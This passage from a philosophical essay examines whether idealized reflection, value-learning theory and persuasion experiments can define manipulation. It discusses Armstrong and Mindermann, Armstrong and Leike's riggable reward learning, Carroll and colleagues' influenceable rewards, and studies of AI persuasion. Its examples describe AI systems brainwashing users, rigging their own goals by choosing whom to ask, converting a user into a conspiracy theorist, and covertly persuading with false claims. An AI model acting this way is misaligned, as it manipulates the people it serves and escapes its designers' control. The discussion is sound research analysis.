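A friend of Carlsmith's was upset at the thought that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend doesn't have to obey that self. If he would become like Voldemort under certain conditions, that is one more fact about the world, and he can decide how to respond to it.

Idealized selves can still be useful as advisors. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, see how other people live and watch how different choices would turn out. In a more ambitious version, the ghost copies itself and builds a civilization whose members watch over any ghost that explores a dangerous idea. He would defer to the ghosts at first but trust them less as they became stranger. Eventually there might be no fact to discover about whether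 they had gone wrong, and he would have to decide whether to follow them.

The choice need not be completely open. Carlsmith expects hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. Similarly, people who disagree about voting procedures can all reject one that would be disastrous for everybody. Carlsmith admits he can't fully explain why the remaining choices aren't arbitrary, but he notes that we aren't indifferent to them, as we would be to a choice between two identical tins of soup.

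For someone deciding how to live, this is a reasonable answer to the five-step argument. A norm does have to come from outside the procedure, but on this view that isn't a defect. If Owen decides that appeals to guilt may count after all, there is no better authority he should have consulted. But this answer doesn't preserve what matters to defenders of the constitutive reading, who hoped that idealized reflection would determine what Owen should value. On Carlsmith's view, it does so only after Owen has chosen which reflection to trust.

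The choice can also result from manipulation. Carlsmith says a choice that creates a standard is in a sense infallible, since there is nothing for it to get wrong. Suppose the revolutionary chooses, with great conviction, to trust the outlook her kidnappers gave her. If her choice creates her standard, the kidnappers have succeeded completely. If her choice doesn't count because they manipulated her into it, then choosing also needs a non-manipulation condition, which returns us to the first step of the argument. Carlsmith could reply that nobody chooses free of all influence, and that we too are using our own standards when we object to what the kidnappers did. Both points are true, but they don't settle whether to treat her choice as hers.

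The problem is worse when one person chooses for others. Owen can decide which influences to accept in his own life, but the builders of a powerful AI system would be deciding for everyone whose reflection counts and under what conditions. Yudkowsky recognizes this, writing that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

Yudkowsky also suggests a way to make it fairly. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligent AI and are sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't listen, so they look for advice that would help even somebody with deeply mistaken values, and then follow it themselves. Yudkowsky likewise follows the advice he would give them. He thinks both sides would recommend extrapolating what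 people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and including everybody.

This test helps anyone choosing a standard because it stops them from writing their own conclusions into the standard. It works for people who fear they may be wrong and would rather not fight over the result. A programmer certain of his values would see no reason to take the test, and someone who thought certainty was a sign of faith might have learned to regard the fear of being wrong as a temptation.

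## What AI systems and experiments can establish without a standard

A programmer who doesn't want to write his own values into an AI system could have it infer people's values by watching them. If the system could also learn from watching them which of their choices came from manipulation, he wouldn't have to define manipulation first. Some researchers have studied mathematically what such a system could learn, and others have measured how much AI systems can change people's minds.

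### One purchase, five explanations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. Most of these methods assume that people pursue their wants well, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so a system has to learn how they make decisions as well as what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a system could learn both from behaviour alone.

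They divide a person into two parts. The *reward function*, R, gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. The *planner*, p, turns those numbers into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Together, R and p produce the *policy*, π, which is what the person would do in each situation, so p(R) = π. The system is given π and has to recover p and R.

Suppose Tom saves his spare money unless he sees a certain advertisement for running shoes, in which case he buys the shoes. At least five explanations fit this behavior.

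| Explanation | Value of saving / buying, no ad | Value of saving / buying, after the ad | How Tom chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | He does what he values most |
| Anti-rational | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | He does what he values least |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | He follows fixed habits |
| Misled | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | He does what he values most, until the ad makes him buy |
| Reminded | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | He does what he values most, but forgets about shoes until he sees the ad |

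The anti-rational Tom has the opposite values to the rational Tom but always chooses what he values least, so the two act identically. The same reversal works for any planner p and reward function R that explain his behaviour π. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that *any* reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Watching Tom for longer wouldn't reveal which explanation is right, because they assume the system already knows what he would do in every situation.

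Few of us would take the anti-rational or indifferent Tom seriously. The last two rows are harder to choose between. In one the advertisement manipulated Tom, and in the other it reminded him of something he wanted.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The strange explanations are very simple by this measure.

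Any explanation has to predict everything Tom does, so it can't be much shorter than a description of his behaviour. The indifferent explanation is hardly longer than that description, since it adds only that he wants nothing. The rational explanation in the table adds a rule that gives 1 to whatever Tom does and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational explanation adds a couple of minus signs to the rational one. All three are close to the shortest possible explanation, at least in any programming language that can express these steps briefly.

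A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it must describe Tom's biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's reasoning would have to specify the strength of this effect for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, but they can't prove it because nobody has formally defined "sensible". Even without the conjecture, simplicity would fail because it can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its exact opposite.

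They conclude that a system needs some *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree on when someone has made a mistake, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### Which assumptions would help with Tom?

We could assume that people generally do what they want. This excludes the anti-rational and indifferent Toms without favouring either shoes or savings, so it is a fairly harmless reasoning standard. But it also favours the rational Tom, who wants the shoes once he has seen the advertisement. If we applied it to everyone, successful manipulation would always look like a change of preference, and the surgeon's Lonnie-Plus would appear to want to run the surgeon's errands.

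Saying that the advertisement misled Tom assumes that he wanted to save all along and that it made him worse at saving, while saying that it reminded him assumes that he wanted shoes all along. Asking him won't settle this by itself, because his answers are part of his behaviour. If he is delighted on Monday and regrets the purchase on Thursday, the system needs a reason to trust one answer over the other. Trusting Thursday's answer because he has had time to think relies on another reasoning standard.

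The proof concerns only behaviour, however, so it does not cover every descriptive fact. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has those cards. These opposite wants lead to the same call. If we could read the program in her head and found that it called whenever her cards gave her a better than even chance of winning, we would know she was after the money, provided we had understood what its parts stood for.

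Similarly, a brain scan might one day show whether the advertisement made Tom aware of a discount or revived a memory of children laughing at his old shoes. This would be progress, and the proof does not rule it out, but we would still have to decide whether buying shoes because of that memory was a mistake.

### Overriding what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann also try to define when an AI system *overrides* a person's reward function. It does so when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high *regret*, meaning that they do much worse by that reward function than they could have. The advertisement overrides Tom if he wants to save but helps him if he wants shoes, so the definition can be applied only after somebody has decided what he wants.

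It also has no "natural zero or default", as they put it. Tom probably isn't perfectly rational, so a system that leaves him alone misses a chance to make him better at saving, and this definition counts that as overriding him too.

A system might even override Tom while almost certain that it shouldn't. Suppose it is 99% sure that he wants savings, and thinks there is a 1% chance that whatever he pursues after being brainwashed is what he really wants in that situation. Leaving him alone is worth 10. Brainwashing him to pursue something very easy to supply would be worth 100 if that were his real want, and 9.5 if savings were. Its expected value is

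0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.405,

so the system brainwashes him. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a system may act on an unlikely theory of what people want if the theory promises a large enough reward.

### Choosing which parent to ask

A system that learns its goals while acting has a further opportunity to manipulate people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such a system to a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer. In the example, banking offers an easy reward of 10 and medicine a reward of only 1.

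If the child's parents agree, asking either one reveals the answer. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning *uninfluenceable*, because the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world that the learner can't change. But if the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor", she can choose her goal by choosing whom to ask. Learning is *riggable* when the learner's actions can change the reward function it ends up with on average.

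Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point.

| Whom the child asks | Score if banking is the goal | Score if medicine is the goal | Goal she ends up with | Her final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banking | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

Asking her father is better by 1 point whichever goal she should have. But a child who maximizes her final score will give up that point and ask her mother, because this gives her the goal that is easier to achieve.

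A weaker property, *unriggability*, requires only that the learner can't change the average. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child has an even chance of either career whichever parent she asks. But when her parents disagree, her choice of parent still decides her career. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that this can matter. A coin toss assigns a player one side, and the player's goal is to win with it. Before the toss, the player can change the goal to losing with the assigned side. Each colour still has an even chance of being the one the player wants to win, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

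Another experiment placed simulated agents on a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. Until it asked a parent, an agent treated each career as half right, so the ordinary agent learned to avoid its parents and go straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure, but −0.1 by the goal either parent would have given it.

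### What would have happened otherwise

Armstrong and colleagues propose a fix that works for any learning process. If we tell a system to maximize whatever goal somebody writes in an envelope during the next hour, it can write an easy goal itself. They suggest instead telling it to maximize the goal that *would have been* in the envelope if nobody had turned the system on. It can still write in the envelope, but doing so no longer changes its goal.

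The designer chooses a default policy, and the correct reward function is whatever the learner would have learned by following that policy. In the simulation, the default was to go directly to the mother. An agent with this repair treated the answer she would have given as correct, even if it never asked her. When she would have said "doctor", the agent went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

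This default course is a descriptive baseline. It removes the agent's reason to avoid its mother or push her towards an easier answer, and the designer doesn't need an opinion about banking or medicine. But when the parents disagree, the designer's choice of default determines the answer. If the default had been to visit the father, the same agent would have aimed at medicine.

The default course also includes everything other people would have done. Suppose a bank pays a recruiter to visit the mother every week, and he convinces her that doctors are miserable. She would still say "banker" with the AI switched off, so the repair would make the system act on the answer he produced. If the system truthfully told her about his commission and she changed her mind, it would have to ignore her new answer. Nozick's expected course of events had the same weakness, since it can include a beating that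 a slave has every reason to expect.

Another problem is that people usually want to be able to correct an AI system after turning it on. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants to prevent rigging has to settle a great deal in advance.

### Eight ways to serve a changing person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose wants change. Its *dynamic reward Markov decision process* contains a set of situations, a set of actions for the AI, and a set of states of mind, each written θ. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which assigns a reward to any action, including those the AI takes when the person is in a different state of mind. The model also specifies how each action changes the situation and the person.

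In their main example, an AI system decides each day whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it leaves him alone, he returns to normal. Ordinary Bob rates being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. Converted Bob rates being left alone at −100 and seeing more theories at 100.

Suppose the system scores each action by how Bob feels about it at the time, then adds up the scores. Over two days, showing him the theories gives −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone gives 20. Over three days, showing him the theories gives 100, and leaving him alone gives 30. A system that plans at least three days ahead will therefore convert him, although ordinary Bob would hate the idea.

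Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ mainly in which of Bob's judgments count. The table shows what each would lead to with ordinary Bob over three days.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His at each moment | It converts him | It can gain by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | His at the end | It converts him | It ignores any earlier objections |
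| Initial reward | His at the start | It leaves him alone | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones he would have had without the system | It leaves him alone | It can't help him improve on the default course |
| Constrained real-time reward | His at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | It leaves him alone | It may prevent almost any useful action |
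| Myopic reward | His now, ignoring the future | It leaves him alone | It can still choose harmful short-term influence |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks | It depends on the designer | The designer needs a reason for the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self he could become | It leaves him alone | It often allows only inaction |

Several objectives that treat Bob well cause harm in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that optimizes either the initial or the natural shifts objective pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while he is miserable. A system that optimizes the myopic objective serves clickbait, which people enjoy once before they lose trust in what the system shows them.

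Some of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Many recommender systems reward clicks as people make them, which is close to the real-time objective. Developers often train chatbots on people's judgments of answers they have just read, which is closer to the final objective and may reward flattery. Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's proposal as privileged reward because it relies on the judgment of an idealized self that someone has chosen as correct.

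### When every possible self has a veto

ParetoUD is one of their own suggestions. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if every self the person could become expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ.

From the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no other passing policy would be better for some selves without being worse for others. This avoids deciding which influences are legitimate, because the system may influence people only in ways that all their possible selves accept.

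But requiring every possible self to accept a policy gives some odd selves a veto. If the system could turn Bob into a gambling addict, the addict is one of his possible selves, and that self may object to any policy that shows Bob fewer betting advertisements than he would otherwise see. Removing the addict's veto would require a reason to distrust his judgment. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is often the only policy that every self accepts.

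Inaction can also be hard to define. A news feed, for example, has to show people something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary. Feeds that sorted stories by date, by readers' votes or by an editor's judgment would each give people a different default course.

### Bob and Diana

In another case, Diana is slumped on the sofa looking at her phone, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she gives −100 to the nudge and 10 to being left alone. Once she has exercised, she gives 100 to being nudged and −100 to being left alone. These are the same numbers as Bob's, and her state of mind changes in the same way.

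Any rule that uses only this information must therefore treat Bob and Diana alike. If we think the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no such rule can be right about both. Some people would also object to nudging Diana, and Carroll and colleagues take that worry about paternalism seriously. But people should treat the two cases alike only if they think that is right, not because the model represents them identically.

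We could add a standard of factual accuracy to the model. That might be enough to distinguish Bob from Diana, because conspiracy theories are mostly false, while exercise tends to make people healthier. But it wouldn't help if the system showed Bob the slaughterhouse film and he became a committed vegetarian, with the same numbers as before, because everything in the film is accurate.

*Constructive Alignment*, which builds on this model, proposes steering how people's preferences develop instead of leaving them untouched. It requires the changes to be coherent, reflectively endorsed, based on good information and "bounded against manipulation". It also presents evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. If so, a system can't always observe how preferences would develop by default without changing that development. A designer can limit how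 much manipulation the system may use, but only after deciding which influences count as manipulation.

### What persuasion experiments measure

Experiments with real people avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers can compare people who talked to an AI persuader with people who didn't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

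Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and researched them in advance, and they moved opinions by 8.3 points. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Much of this advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems provided. They wrote 294 words per message on average, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers made the AI systems write short messages at human speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

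Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up, as the correlation between the share of false claims and the impression that the partner had lied was only 0.05. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* describes an earlier study that checked nearly half a million claims by chatbots and found that arguments packed with factual claims were the most persuasive but also tended to be less accurate.

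Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Researchers can therefore measure concealment as well as accuracy, and test whether concealment affects persuasion. Other experiments Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

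*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested secret persuasion more directly. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

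Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The small effect of secret persuasion is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into ordinary use, although it could be larger for people who discuss the subject more often.

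### From measurements to a verdict

None of these measurements requires a view about which policies people should support. But effect size is not a good measure of manipulation, because a chatbot can try to manipulate someone and fail, and a good argument can change someone's mind completely. The open conversation had a far larger effect than the secret campaign, yet most of us would call the secret campaign more manipulative, which fits the definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

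The fading of an effect doesn't show manipulation either. People forget most of the chemistry they learned at school, but that doesn't mean their teachers manipulated them.

Checking for accuracy and concealment is more promising. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding this process by deceiving them. If a chatbot pretends to be a nurse and invents a study about vaccines, checking its claims and identity is enough to show that it manipulated people in this sense. This requires a standard of truth and openness, but no view about vaccination policy.

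But checking individual claims misses some deception. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) includes a warning that arguments made of accurate claims can still mislead by omission. For example, a chatbot could make only true statements about the cost of a new railway and never mention its passengers. To test whether the omission mattered, researchers could give people the missing facts and see whether they changed their minds again. Someone would still have to choose which facts to add, since no conversation can include every fact about a railway.

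Carlsmith and Shulman suggested testing whether an influence could have persuaded anyone of anything, and experimenters have also come close to doing this. AIhub describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to a chatbot promoting one of two presidential candidates, and the chatbots could move voters toward either one. So a chatbot's success in changing someone's vote is weak evidence that its candidate is better. The result doesn't show that either chatbot manipulated anyone, because there may be good reasons to vote for each candidate, and two honest friends could have had the same effect.

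The hardest verdicts concern what people care about. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what donations achieve. Participants also rated the AI higher than the fundraisers for making them expect to regret giving nothing, but this may just mean they found it more convincing overall.

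We could check everything the AI told a donor about the charity and find it all true. Suppose she gave the whole pound because she would have felt bad about keeping it. An altruist who read the transcript might think the AI had helped her notice something important. Someone converted by the egoist novel might think it had made her feel guilty about keeping her own money, and we could not find out which of them was right by measuring the conversation further.
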